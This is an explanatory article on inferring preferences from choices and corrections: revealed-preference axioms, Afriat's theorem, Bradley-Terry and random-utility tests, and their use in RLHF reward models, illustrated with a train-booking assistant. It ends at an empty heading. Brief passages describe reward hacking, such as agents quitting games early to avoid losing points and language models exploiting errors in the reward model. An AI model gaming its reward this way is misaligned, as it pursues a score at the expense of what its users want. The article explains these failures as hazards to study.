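# Identifying human preferences from choices and corrections

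## What does it mean to recover someone's preferences from what they choose and correct?

Recovering someone's preferences means working out what they want from what they do. Economists have tried this with purchases since the 1930s. AI developers now try it by recording which of a system's outputs people pick as better and how people step in to change what the system has done. They use this record to estimate a numerical score, then train the system to earn high scores. The estimate can fail because no fixed set of preferences could have produced the record, or because several could have and the developers settled on the wrong one.

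A small example helps to distinguish these. A software travel assistant books train journeys for one traveller. One trip has four possible itineraries. Itinerary *a* is direct and takes four hours; *b* has one change and takes five hours; *c* has two changes and takes six; *d* has three and takes seven. The assistant proposes one of them, and the traveller can accept it, replace it with another itinerary, edit it (by moving the departure an hour later, say) or cancel it. The assistant stores each proposal with the traveller's response, and its developers want to learn from this record what it should propose next time.

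### Preferences, utility and menus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation. Someone who prefers *a* to *b* ranks *a* above *b*, which does not mean that *a* is better in some impersonal sense. A preference ordering covers all the options and is both complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person either ranks one higher or holds them equally good. Transitivity means that if *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* is at least as good as *c*, then *a* is at least as good as *c*.

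A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference is complete and transitive, as Dean (2015) recalls in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. This function is never unique. If the traveller ranks the itineraries in alphabetical order, the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 3, 2 and 1. Ordinal information gives only the ranking, so it cannot distinguish these two lists. Cardinal information also gives the relative size of the differences between utilities.

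The usual way to get cardinal information is to watch people choose between gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. Suppose the direct train is full. The traveller can take *b* for certain, or join a waiting list that leads to *a* with probability one half and otherwise to *d*. Under the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1, the waiting list has an expected utility of 2.5, so *b*, at 3, is the better booking. Under 100, 3, 2 and 1, the waiting list has an expected utility of 50.5 and is the better booking. Both functions imply the same choices between certain itineraries, but opposite choices in this gamble.

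A menu is the set of options from which a person chooses, and choice data list each menu with the option the person took from it. Revealed preference is the ranking implied by choosing one option when another was available, so taking *b* is evidence against *a* only if *a* was on the menu. People may also consider only some of the options available to them. Dean gives the example of a buyer in a large wine shop, whose bottle is almost certainly not his favourite in the shop because he has not searched every shelf. A traveller who reads only the assistant's top suggestion is in much the same position.

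A correction is any human act that changes what a system does or has produced, such as a veto, a replacement, an edit, a push on a robot's arm or a takeover of the controls. An override is a correction that rejects the system's proposal, with or without naming a substitute. Replacing *a* with *b* and cancelling *a* are both overrides. Moving the departure by an hour is a correction but not an override, because it keeps the proposal.

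These acts provide different evidence about what the traveller prefers. A replacement shows which option the traveller turned down and which one they wanted instead. A cancellation shows only what they turned down. An edit can create a journey that was not on any menu. Although an acceptance is not a correction, it may still be evidence, unless the traveller did not look.

### From human choices to a trained system

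In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes or steps. Writing that function by hand is hard for a task such as "be a good travel assistant". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the handwritten score with one that developers estimate from people's responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the term broadly, to include feedback in the form of comparisons, rankings, numerical ratings, corrections or remarks in ordinary language.

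*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes in statistical terms the common three-stage procedure for language models. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons, since people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. In one example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, the question is whether the model knows who the South African president is. The annotator preferred an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source over one that names Jacob Zuma.

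Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned estimate of the reward function. They often take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with a component that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts the model until the responses people chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they passed over. Developers usually relate the numbers to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their utilities.

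In the last stage, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers generally subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model it started from. Without this penalty, the language model may exploit errors in the reward model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues point out that direct preference optimisation still assumes a single hidden utility scale behind people's choices.

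The travel assistant could learn in the same way. Its reward model would score itineraries, and the assistant would propose whatever scored highest.

### Does any utility fit, and does only one?

Choice data are rationalisable if at least one fixed utility function could have produced them. A quantity is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Three short records from the traveller show how these two properties differ. For now, we assume that the traveller is never indifferent between any two of the four itineraries, which leaves 24 possible rankings.

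| Record | Choices | Rankings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A | *a* from {*a, b, c, d*}; *b* from {*b, c, d*}; *c* from {*c, d*} | One: *a, b, c, d* |
| B | *a* from {*a, b, c, d*}; *b* from {*b, c*} | Three: *a, b, c, d*; *a, b, d, c*; *a, d, b, c* |
| C | *a* from {*a, b*}; *b* from {*b, c*}; *c* from {*a, c*} | None |

Record A determines the ranking. Record B shows that *d* ranks below *a*, but not its exact position. Record C has the same form as one of Dean's examples. Each choice in it is unremarkable by itself, but together they put *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*. No assignment of numbers to the options can represent this ordering, because *a* would need a number greater than itself.

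The assumption about ties matters here because a traveller who regarded all four itineraries as equally good could have chosen anything from any menu. Total indifference therefore fits every record, including Record C. One remedy, which Dean discusses, is to rule out ties by assumption. He concedes that this is harsh, because someone who does not care whether a screwdriver has a red or a blue handle, and sometimes buys one and sometimes the other, has done nothing irrational. Without some such restriction, though, the answer to the existence question is yes for all data, so it tests nothing.

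### What more data can and cannot settle

Record B leaves doubt because it contains too few choices. If the traveller also chose between *b* and *d*, and then if necessary between *c* and *d*, only one ranking would be left. More choices would not help with Record C, because they can eliminate rankings but cannot restore one that earlier choices have excluded.

Some ambiguity can remain no matter how much data there is. Suppose every menu that the assistant offers contains *a*, and the traveller always takes it. Even a million such choices would show only that *a* comes first, not how the traveller ranks the other three. The ranking is then partially identifiable, meaning that unlimited data narrow it to a set of candidates but not to one. Changing the menus would fix this. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), which studies when estimates converge on a person's true preference,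 makes the general point that partial observability usually leads to partial identification.

The spacing of the utilities is harder to identify, because no menu of itineraries with certain outcomes helps. Record A fixes the ranking completely, yet utilities of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100, 3, 2, 1 fit it equally well. To choose between them, a researcher needs different evidence, such as choices between gambles, or an added assumption about how differences in utility affect the frequency of choices. Bradley-Terry is an assumption of the second kind, but it still doesn't fix the absolute level of the rewards, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The order of the traveller's preferences can therefore be identifiable even when their spacing is not.

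Even a very long record of choices can fail to reveal a preference that complete data would identify. Four itineraries allow only a handful of menus, but real options vary continuously in price and departure time, so no finite record can cover them all. *Preference Identification* (2018) proves that, as the number of observed choices grows, a sequence of continuous preferences can fit all the choices made so far at every stage and still approach total indifference, even when the complete data would identify the person's true preference. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering utility*, conclude that identification in the usual sense is not enough to recover a utility function from a finite experiment. Their positive results rely on extra structure, chiefly on outcomes in money, where more can meaningfully be treated as better.

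Even when an estimate converges, it may do so slowly. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) examines statistical models of choice under uncertainty. In one simulation, doubling the number of choices with unknown odds cut the error in one identifiable parameter by about 27 per cent, but swapping in an equal number of choices with known odds made no clear difference. Neither result followed from the proof that the parameter was identifiable.

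### Where the two lines of work come from

Economic work on this question begins with Paul Samuelson, who introduced revealed preference in a 1938 article. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. He also had the philosophical aim of defining preference through choice, without reference to anything mental, and proposed to "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

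On that view there is little to recover, because a preference is just a pattern of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not go as far as he did, and they now use the method to derive orderings from observed choices and to test whether those choices are consistent. Those who take preferences to be states of mind have a strong objection to the radical version, which is that choices also depend on beliefs. A person choosing a university course, for example, acts on beliefs about where it will lead as well as on a ranking of the results. The process that turns a person's preferences and beliefs into choices, whether rational or not, is called a decision rule, and anyone who infers preferences from choices has to assume something about that rule.

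The second line comes from computer science and concerns behaviour that unfolds over many steps. Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the reward cannot be identified even from perfect information about optimal behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell presented the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They say a key difficulty in every version they treat is that a large set of rewards fits the behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, just as total indifference makes all choices rational.

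### Why a well-fitting reward can still be the wrong one

Suppose the traveller carries a heavy suitcase and cares only about the number of changes. The developers fit a reward model to a long record of choices among *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the model learns to score itineraries by their length, giving them minus 4, minus 5, minus 6 and minus 7. A correct model would score them by their changes, giving them 0, minus 1, minus 2 and minus 3. The two sets of scores differ by a constant, so they predict the same choice from every menu, with the same probabilities under Bradley-Terry. The developers therefore cannot tell the two models apart by checking further choices among these four journeys.

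Then engineering works slow the direct train to six and a half hours. The model that scores by length now ranks *b* first, and the traveller drags the suitcase across a platform. The assistant had the same error under the old timetable, but it didn't show because the direct train still ranked first.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same hazard in handwritten rewards. A reward can be tied to something that usually accompanies the true objective but has no value in itself, and rewards that look well defined can produce unexpected behaviour when conditions shift or when a system optimises them too hard. Their examples include agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. They see human feedback as a partial answer because people can keep responding while the system learns, but they note that researchers dispute how far it solves the problem. In the traveller's case, a single override,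 *b* replaced by *a*, would show that length was the wrong measure, but the traveller has to notice the extra change in time to override the choice.

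## When are choices consistent with one stable utility ordering?

In Record C, the traveller took *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, and no ranking fits. The conflict is easy to see in three choices, but in a log of several thousand it could run through dozens of itineraries, and nobody would find it by reading. Economists have worked out conditions that a computer can check and that hold exactly when some fixed utility function fits the record. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) lists Samuelson (1938), Houthakker (1950), Richter (1966, 1971) and Sen (1971) among the classic papers on such conditions. The condition that applies depends on whether the record holds single picks from menus, amounts bought at known prices, or repeated choices that vary from day to day.

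### Choices from finite menus

The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids direct contradictions between choices. If someone takes *x* from a menu that contains *y*, they must never take *y* from a menu that contains *x*. A traveller who takes itinerary *a* from {*a, b, c*} and *b* from {*a, b*} violates the axiom. Unless *a* and *b* are tied, the traveller took the lower-ranked itinerary in one of those choices.

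Record C passes the weak axiom because each pair of itineraries appears together on only one menu, so the traveller cannot directly contradict an earlier choice. The strong axiom also rules out indirect contradictions, in which a chain of revealed preferences leads back to the option it started from. Record C fails the strong axiom because its three choices form such a chain.

You can check the strong axiom by drawing a point for each option and, for every choice, an arrow from the chosen option to each of the others on that menu. You then find a point with no arrow leading into it, put that option at the top of a list, and erase the point and all its arrows. You repeat this with the remaining points, adding each option below the last. If every point is eventually erased, the list is a ranking that fits all the choices, because every arrow leads from a higher option to a lower one. Giving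 higher options larger numbers turns the list into a utility function.

The search can also get stuck, with an arrow leading into every remaining point. In that case there is a cycle, because a walk backwards along the arrows from any remaining point never has to stop, and with finitely many points it must return to one it has already passed. The strong axiom rules out such cycles, so it is sufficient for a fitting utility as well as necessary.

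In Record C the search is stuck at the first step. In Record B, the traveller took *a* from all four itineraries and then *b* from {*b, c*}, which gives arrows from *a* to each of the others and from *b* to *c*. Itinerary *a* comes off first. Either *b* or *d* can come next, since neither then has an arrow leading into it. If *b* is next, *c* and *d* can follow in either order, but if *d* is next, *b* must come before *c*, so three rankings fit Record B. If each stage has only one candidate, only one ranking without ties fits.

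The weak axiom is easier to check, and it is sufficient for a stable utility ordering if the record covers the right menus. Suppose the assistant also offers {*a, b, c*} to the traveller who produced Record C. Taking *a* would contradict the choice of *c* from {*a, c*}, taking *b* would contradict the choice of *a* from {*a, b*}, and taking *c* would contradict the choice of *b* from {*b, c*}. Whichever option the traveller takes, the indirect contradiction in Record C becomes a direct one, which violates the weak axiom. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) proves more generally that the weak axiom is sufficient if the record covers every menu of some size *k* ≥ 3 and no menus smaller than *k*.

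Developers often collect human feedback on AI systems by showing people two outputs at a time. When all the choices are between pairs, the weak axiom of revealed preference can detect only a person who chooses A over B once and B over A another time. Finding a longer inconsistency, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, requires searching for cycles.

Both axioms assume that the option on record is the only one the person would have accepted. Marcel Richter's congruence axiom drops that assumption for records that list every acceptable option on each menu. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that an acceptable option is revealed at least as good as everything else on the menu, and strictly better than any option the person found unacceptable. The axiom allows cycles, provided that none of them contains a strict preference.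 If the traveller says that either *a* or *b* will do, then each is at least as good as the other, which is a cycle the axiom allows. Richter proved that the axiom holds if and only if there is a complete and transitive preference whose best options on every menu are exactly the acceptable ones. His result applies to any kind of option, including train journeys and chatbot answers as well as consumer goods.

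### Purchases under a budget

Few logs record every acceptable option. For purchases, economists usually handle ties by assuming instead that buyers always prefer a little more of something. Under this assumption, a buyer who passes up a cheaper bundle must strictly prefer the one they bought, because they could have taken the cheaper bundle and spent the change on more.

Suppose the traveller spends money on two extras, wi-fi on the train and time in the station lounge. In the first week wi-fi costs £2 an hour and the lounge £1, and the traveller buys two hours of wi-fi and one of lounge time. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the traveller buys one hour of wi-fi and two of lounge time. Each week the chosen bundle costs £5, and the other week's bundle would cost £4. The traveller could therefore have bought the other week's bundle and spent the remaining £1 on more of both extras,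 but didn't. If the traveller prefers more to less, these choices imply that each bundle ranks strictly above the other, which is impossible under one stable utility ordering.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this to any number of purchases. Buying *x* reveals a preference for *x* over *y* if *y* would have cost no more at the same prices, and a strict preference if *y* would have cost less. GARP requires that no cycle of revealed preferences contain a strict one. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) describes both GARP and the congruence axiom as no-cycle conditions that differ in what it means for a preference to fit the data. Under GARP, the purchased bundle must be among the best affordable ones, but other bundles may be equally good.

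Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is all that utility maximisation implies about a finite set of purchases. Number the purchases, and let *pᵢ* be the prices and *xᵢ* the bundle at purchase *i*, so that *pᵢ·xⱼ* is what bundle *j* would have cost at the prices of purchase *i*. In the version that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the following four statements are equivalent:

1. Some preference fits the data for which there is always, close to any bundle, another that the buyer likes better.
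2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers *uᵢ* and positive numbers *λᵢ* such that, for every pair of purchases *i* and *j*, *uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ)*.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the data.

Here *uᵢ* is the utility of bundle *i*, and *λᵢ* is roughly the utility of one more pound at the time of purchase *i*. The inequalities limit how much better bundle *j* can be than bundle *i*, given how much more or less *j* would have cost. For the traveller's two purchases, where each alternative was £1 cheaper, they become *u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁* and *u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂*. Adding these gives *λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0*, which is impossible because *λ₁* and *λ₂* are both positive.

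Part of the proof is short. If a utility function of the kind in statement 4 fits the data, so does the preference it represents, which is of the kind in statement 1. A buyer with such a preference satisfies GARP, because a cycle containing a strict preference would rank some bundle strictly above itself.

Getting from GARP to the numbers is harder. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives a compact argument for the case in which no two bundles cost exactly the same at any recorded purchase. There must be a purchase at which every other recorded bundle would have cost more. Otherwise, every purchase would have a cheaper alternative on record, and moving repeatedly from a bundle to a cheaper alternative would eventually produce a cycle of strict preferences, which GARP rules out. Suppose that suitable numbers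 exist for all the purchases except this one. Its bundle can be given a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities that limit it from above. The purchase's own inequalities then limit how far the other bundles' utilities can exceed that utility. Since every other bundle would have cost more, a large enough *λ* for this purchase satisfies them all. Starting with a single purchase and adding the others one at a time in this way produces numbers for the whole record. When some costs are equal, raising *λ* does not help with those pairs, and Dziewulski and colleagues use a longer construction that follows the bundles' revealed ranking.

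The numbers then give a utility function for all bundles, including those the buyer never bought:

*U(x)* = the smallest, over all purchases *i*, of *uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ)*.

Each expression in this list rises as the quantities rise, so *U* does too. If the buyer could have afforded *x* at purchase *i*, then *pᵢ·(x − xᵢ)* is zero or negative, and *U(x)* is at most *uᵢ*. The inequalities guarantee that *U(xᵢ)* equals *uᵢ*, so no bundle the buyer could have afforded at that purchase has higher utility than the one they chose.

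A researcher can check GARP with the same kind of cycle search as before, drawing an arrow from each purchase to every bundle that would have cost no more and marking the arrows to bundles that would have cost less. Krishnamurthy notes that Warshall's algorithm, a standard method for finding all the routes through a network, does this in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of purchases. For 1,000 purchases that is about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. The researcher can also give the inequalities to a linear programming solver, which either finds suitable numbers or shows that there are none. The test uses only bundles that the person bought at some point. Polisson, Quah and Renou point out in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* that GARP is equivalent to the existence of a suitable increasing utility on those bundles alone.

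With two goods, comparing purchases two at a time is enough. Dziewulski and colleagues credit this to Rose (1958) and to Banerjee and Murphy (2006). With three goods it no longer is, as these purchases show:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of (1,0,1) | Cost of (1,1,0) | Cost of (0,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | (1,0,1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| (3,1,2) | (1,1,0) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| (2,3,1) | (0,1,1) | 3 | 5 | 4 |

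In each purchase, the buyer spends 4 on one bundle, passes up another that costs 3 and cannot afford the third, which costs 5. No two purchases contradict each other, but all three together put (1,0,1) above (1,1,0), (1,1,0) above (0,1,1) and (0,1,1) above (1,0,1). This is the same cycle as in Record C, with prices added.

A sensible buyer can violate GARP when goods come only in whole units. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, someone buys one unit of the first good at prices (3,2) and one unit of the second at prices (2,3). They choose the more expensive good each time, which violates GARP. But if they have 3 to spend and care only about the total number of units, both choices are optimal, because they can't afford more than one unit and have no other use for the money. If they could spend the change on something divisible, even something the researcher doesn't observe, choosing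 the more expensive good would leave them worse off and GARP would apply again. So for whole train journeys, a GARP violation is evidence of inconsistency only if the traveller had a use for the money they could have saved.

### What a consistent record of purchases leaves open

A record of choices that satisfies GARP fits some utility function, and Afriat's theorem provides one. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that because GARP is necessary and sufficient, no further test of the same data can reject utility maximisation once they pass. He proposes applying such checks, which need no human labels, to the choices of language models, and stresses that a coherent model may still have a terrible objective.

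Some properties of the utility function are also untestable. Statement 4 of the theorem is much more demanding than statement 1, yet both fit the same finite records. Krishnamurthy concludes that no finite set of purchases can reveal a violation of continuity, monotonicity (more is better), or concavity (the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the weighted average of their utilities). The result for concavity depends on each good having a fixed price per unit. Polisson and colleagues note that with bulk discounts or other non-linear prices, data can satisfy GARP even when no concave utility function fits them.

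Choices that satisfy GARP can still leave the traveller's preferences undetermined. If the purchases are reversed, the traveller buys (1,2) at prices (2,1) and (2,1) at prices (1,2). Each time, the chosen bundle costs £4 and the other would have cost £5, so neither purchase reveals a preference between them and GARP holds. With *u₁* set to 0 and both *λ*s set to 1, the inequalities allow any *u₂* from −1 to 1. The traveller prefers the first bundle if *u₂* is negative, prefers the second if it is positive, and is indifferent if it is zero.

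Economists use the term "recoverability" for the problem of working out what purchases establish about a person's preferences, and Hal Varian gave the standard treatment in 1982. The main limit, stated in *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), is that if no chain of purchases ranks one bundle at least as high as another, then some preference that fits the data ranks the second bundle strictly above the first. The preferences that fit the data therefore agree only on the rankings that chains of purchases already show.

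That can still be useful for prediction. Suppose that both extras now cost £1 an hour and the traveller has £3 to spend. Without earlier data, the traveller might choose any split from three hours of wi-fi to three hours in the lounge. The two purchases rule out less than one hour of either. If the traveller now took half an hour of wi-fi and two and a half in the lounge, that would imply they liked this bundle at least as much as (1,2), which also costs £3. But in the first week they paid £4 for (1,2) when the half-hour bundle would have cost £3.50, which implies that they strictly prefer (1,2). The forecast therefore narrows to the middle third of the budget line, and the data don't narrow it further.

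The utilities are also only ordinal. For this reason, Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate of the utility is of little use, and works with the whole set of utilities that fit. Krishnamurthy's application is using Afriat's theorem to infer what an adversary's radar is optimising from how it responds to a drone.

### Choices that vary from trial to trial

People often choose differently when offered the same menu again, and a single reversal violates the axioms for single picks. A more lenient approach is to look at how often a person chooses each option and determine which patterns of frequencies a fixed utility with some randomness could produce. Here *p_ab* is the probability of choosing *a* from {*a, b*}, so *p_ba* is one minus *p_ab*.

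In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed a strict condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the odds of choosing one option over another to be the same in every menu that contains both. If the traveller chooses *a* over *b* with odds of two to one, adding *c* may reduce the probability of each but must leave *a* twice as likely as *b*. When every option has some chance of being chosen from every menu that contains it, the condition holds if and only if each option has a fixed positive weight and people choose in proportion to the weights. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the traveller takes *a* from the menu of three with probability 4/7. The logarithms of the weights are utilities, and for menus of two options this rule is the Bradley-Terry model.

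Luce's condition can fail when two options are nearly identical. Suppose the traveller takes *a* and *b* equally often, and the assistant then adds *b′*, the same journey as *b* with a seat in the next carriage. If the traveller is equally likely to choose *b* and *b′*, the condition implies that the probability of choosing *a* falls from one half to one third. But a traveller could reasonably decide first whether to put up with a change, then pick a carriage at random. That traveller would still take *a* half the time, which violates the condition.

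When the record contains only pairs, there are no larger menus to compare, but the Bradley-Terry model still implies a condition on cycles. The log-odds of *a* over *b* are *u_a − u_b*, those of *b* over *c* are *u_b − u_c*, and those of *c* over *a* are *u_c − u_a*. These differences add up to zero, so the odds around the cycle have to multiply to one:

(*p_ab* / *p_ba*) × (*p_bc* / *p_cb*) × (*p_ca* / *p_ac*) = 1.

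If *a* beats *b* with odds of two to one and *b* beats *c* with odds of two to one, then *a* must beat *c* with odds of four to one, or 80 per cent of the time. Conversely, if the odds multiply in this way for every three options, we can reproduce all the pairwise probabilities by setting one option's utility to zero and each other option's utility to its log-odds of beating that option.

A much weaker assumption is that the person follows a ranking each time they choose, but the ranking varies at random. Economists call this a random utility model. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with showing in 1960 that, for pairwise choices, such models are equivalent to mixtures of rankings. The probability of choosing *a* over *b* is then the total probability of the rankings that put *a* above *b*. Every Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to some mixture of rankings,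 but many mixtures don't match any Bradley-Terry model.

Mixtures still have a testable implication. Consider the statements "*a* is above *b*", "*b* is above *c*" and "*c* is above *a*". In any one ranking at most two of them can be true, since all three would make a cycle. Averaging over the rankings in the mixture gives the triangle condition:

*p_ab + p_bc + p_ca ≤ 2*.

The same must hold for the reverse cycle, which is equivalent to the sum above being at least 1.

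Suppose that *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each 60 per cent of the time. The odds are 1.5 at each step and multiply to about 3.4, but Bradley-Terry requires a product of 1, so no single Bradley-Terry utility fits. A mixture of rankings does fit, because the probabilities sum to 1.8, which is within the required range of 1 to 2. One such mixture gives 4/15 of the weight to each of *a, b, c*; *b, c, a*; and *c, a, b*, and 1/15 to each of their reversals. The rankings that put *a* above *b* then have a total weight of 4/15 + 4/15 + 1/15 = 9/15, or 60 per cent, and the same holds for the other two pairs.

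If each probability is 70 per cent instead, the sum is 2.1 and no mixture of rankings fits either. An average of 2.1 would require all three statements to be true together at least a tenth of the time, and no ranking makes all three true. The highest probability a mixture can fit is two thirds, which it reaches when the rankings *a, b, c*; *b, c, a*; and *c, a, b* are equally common.

Real data can fall between the two conditions without any cycle in the majority choices. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, takes an example from an earlier experiment on snack foods, in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 per cent of the time. Bradley-Terry would predict about 88 per cent for the last figure from the first two. Any formula in which the frequency of a choice depends only on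 where the two options lie on one utility scale would predict at least 84 per cent, because KitKat is further from fruit snacks than from M&M's on that scale. Si shows that a population of people who each keep to one fixed ranking could have produced the figures, with 58 per cent ranking KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 39 per cent ranking fruit snacks first, and the remaining 3 per cent ranking KitKat first and M&M's last.

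Si also considers another explanation, in which one person has a fixed utility but finds some pairs harder to compare than others. If *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c* 90 per cent of the time, but *a* beats *c* only 60 per cent of the time, the person may have a stable ranking and find *a* and *c* hard to compare. No mixture of rankings can produce those figures. Failing the Bradley-Terry condition therefore doesn't prove that someone lacks a stable ordering, because the model makes assumptions about noise as well as utility.

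The table compares these cases with the one where two steps have odds of two to one and *c* beats *a* 20 per cent of the time. In the snack example, *a* is KitKat, *b* is M&M's and *c* is fruit snacks.

| Case | *p_ab*, *p_bc*, *p_ca* | Product of odds | Sum | Single Bradley-Terry utility? | Mixture of rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-one steps | 2/3, 2/3, 0.2 | 1 | 1.53 | Yes | Yes |
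| Snack foods | 0.84, 0.58, 0.39 | 4.6 | 1.81 | No | Yes |
| Cycle at 60 per cent | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 | No | Yes |
| Cycle at 70 per cent | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 12.7 | 2.1 | No | No |
| Hard comparison | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 54 | 2.2 | No | No |

A simpler check, weak stochastic transitivity, tests only whether the majority choices form a ranking. If *a* is chosen over *b* at least half the time, and *b* over *c* at least half the time, then *a* must be chosen over *c* at least half the time. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out that this condition and the mixture condition do not imply each other. The 60 per cent cycle fits a mixture but fails the majority check, while the hard comparison passes the majority check but does not fit a mixture.

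For up to five options, a full set of pairwise probabilities fits some mixture of rankings if and only if every three options satisfy the triangle condition. With six or more, a mixture has to satisfy further inequalities. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) notes that a manageable complete list of these inequalities appears infeasible, because a related problem is computationally hard. Developers who compare hundreds of outputs can still use the triangle condition to rule out a mixture, but satisfying it for every three outputs doesn't prove that one exists. All these conditions apply to true probabilities, so researchers with a limited number of trials have to allow for sampling error.

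### What "stable" adds

A person's preferences can be transitive at every moment and still change from one moment to the next. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports an experiment in which people chose between every pair of five items, up to 15 times per pair. The researchers tested the resulting choice percentages against the triangle condition. Someone whose percentages meet this condition may still be using a different ranking from one trial to the next.

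The tests for single picks and purchases require one ordering to fit the entire record. If the traveller's utility could change between any two choices, every record would pass, including Record C and the two purchases that cost £5 each, because for each choice there is a utility function that ranks the chosen option highest.

How a researcher describes the options also affects whether choices appear consistent. If the log treats the direct train on Monday and the direct train on Tuesday as different options, no option appears on two menus, so no arrow leads into another and there can be no cycle. A description that is too coarse can make consistent choices look inconsistent. Suppose engineering works make the direct train, *a*, slower than *b*, which has a change. A traveller might take *a* with a suitcase and *b* without one. If the log leaves out the luggage, these two choices from {*a,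 b*} violate the weak axiom, although one fixed utility over journeys with and without luggage explains both.

The mixture test lets the ranking change from one choice to the next, but requires that how often each ranking occurs not depend on the menu. If these frequencies can vary with the menu, the 70 per cent cycle also fits. In that case, *a* can be above *b* in 70 per cent of rankings when the assistant offers {*a, b*}, *b* above *c* in 70 per cent when it offers {*b, c*}, and *c* above *a* in 70 per cent when it offers {*a, c*}.

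## How much does passing or failing a consistency test show?

Someone who chooses by tossing a coin has no ranking to recover, but a short record of their choices may satisfy the strong axiom by luck. A pass is good evidence of a stable ordering only if random choices would probably have failed. The probability that random choices fail is the power of the test, and it depends heavily on which menus the record covers.

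### How often would random choices pass?

Suppose a person chooses once between every pair of *n* options, tossing a fair coin each time. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs with two possible results each, so there are 2^(*n*(*n*−1)/2) equally likely records. Every ranking without ties produces exactly one record free of cycles, and every such record comes from exactly one ranking. Since there are *n*! rankings, the probability of a cycle-free record is

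*n*! / 2^(*n*(*n*−1)/2).

| Options | Pairs | Chance that random choices pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | about 12% |
| 6 | 15 | about 2% |
| 10 | 45 | about 1 in 10 million |

Passing means very little with three options, but with ten it is close to conclusive evidence that the choices were not random, provided that the record covers every pair. If the assistant asks the traveller only about *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, and *c* and *d*, no set of answers can form a cycle. Developers who show an annotator two new answers to every prompt and never reuse an answer will also get a record that passes, however long it is. Records of overrides can have a similar weakness.

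Larger menus can also raise the test's power. Someone choosing at random from the three menus in Record A, which have four, three and two itineraries, would pass only a third of the time, compared with three quarters of the time for the three pairs in Record C.

Purchases have no such simple formula, so economists use a simulation that Bronars proposed in 1987. It replaces the buyer with one who picks a point at random on each budget line, and counts how often this imaginary buyer violates GARP. For the traveller's two purchases, we can calculate the rate by hand. The traveller spent £5 each week, at prices of £2 and £1 that swapped between weeks. The two choices contradict each other only if each week's bundle was affordable in the other week. In the first week, that means buying more than 1⅔ of a possible 2½ hours of wi-fi, a range that covers a third of the budget line. In the second week,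 the same applies to the lounge. A random buyer therefore contradicts themselves only one time in nine, so passing this test would have shown almost nothing about the traveller.

If prices had stayed the same and only the traveller's budget had grown, the two budget lines would not have crossed and no violation would have been possible. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) write in *Ever Since Allais* that the power of a budget experiment depends on how often the budgets intersect and how many decisions each person makes.

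### Measuring how far a record is from consistent

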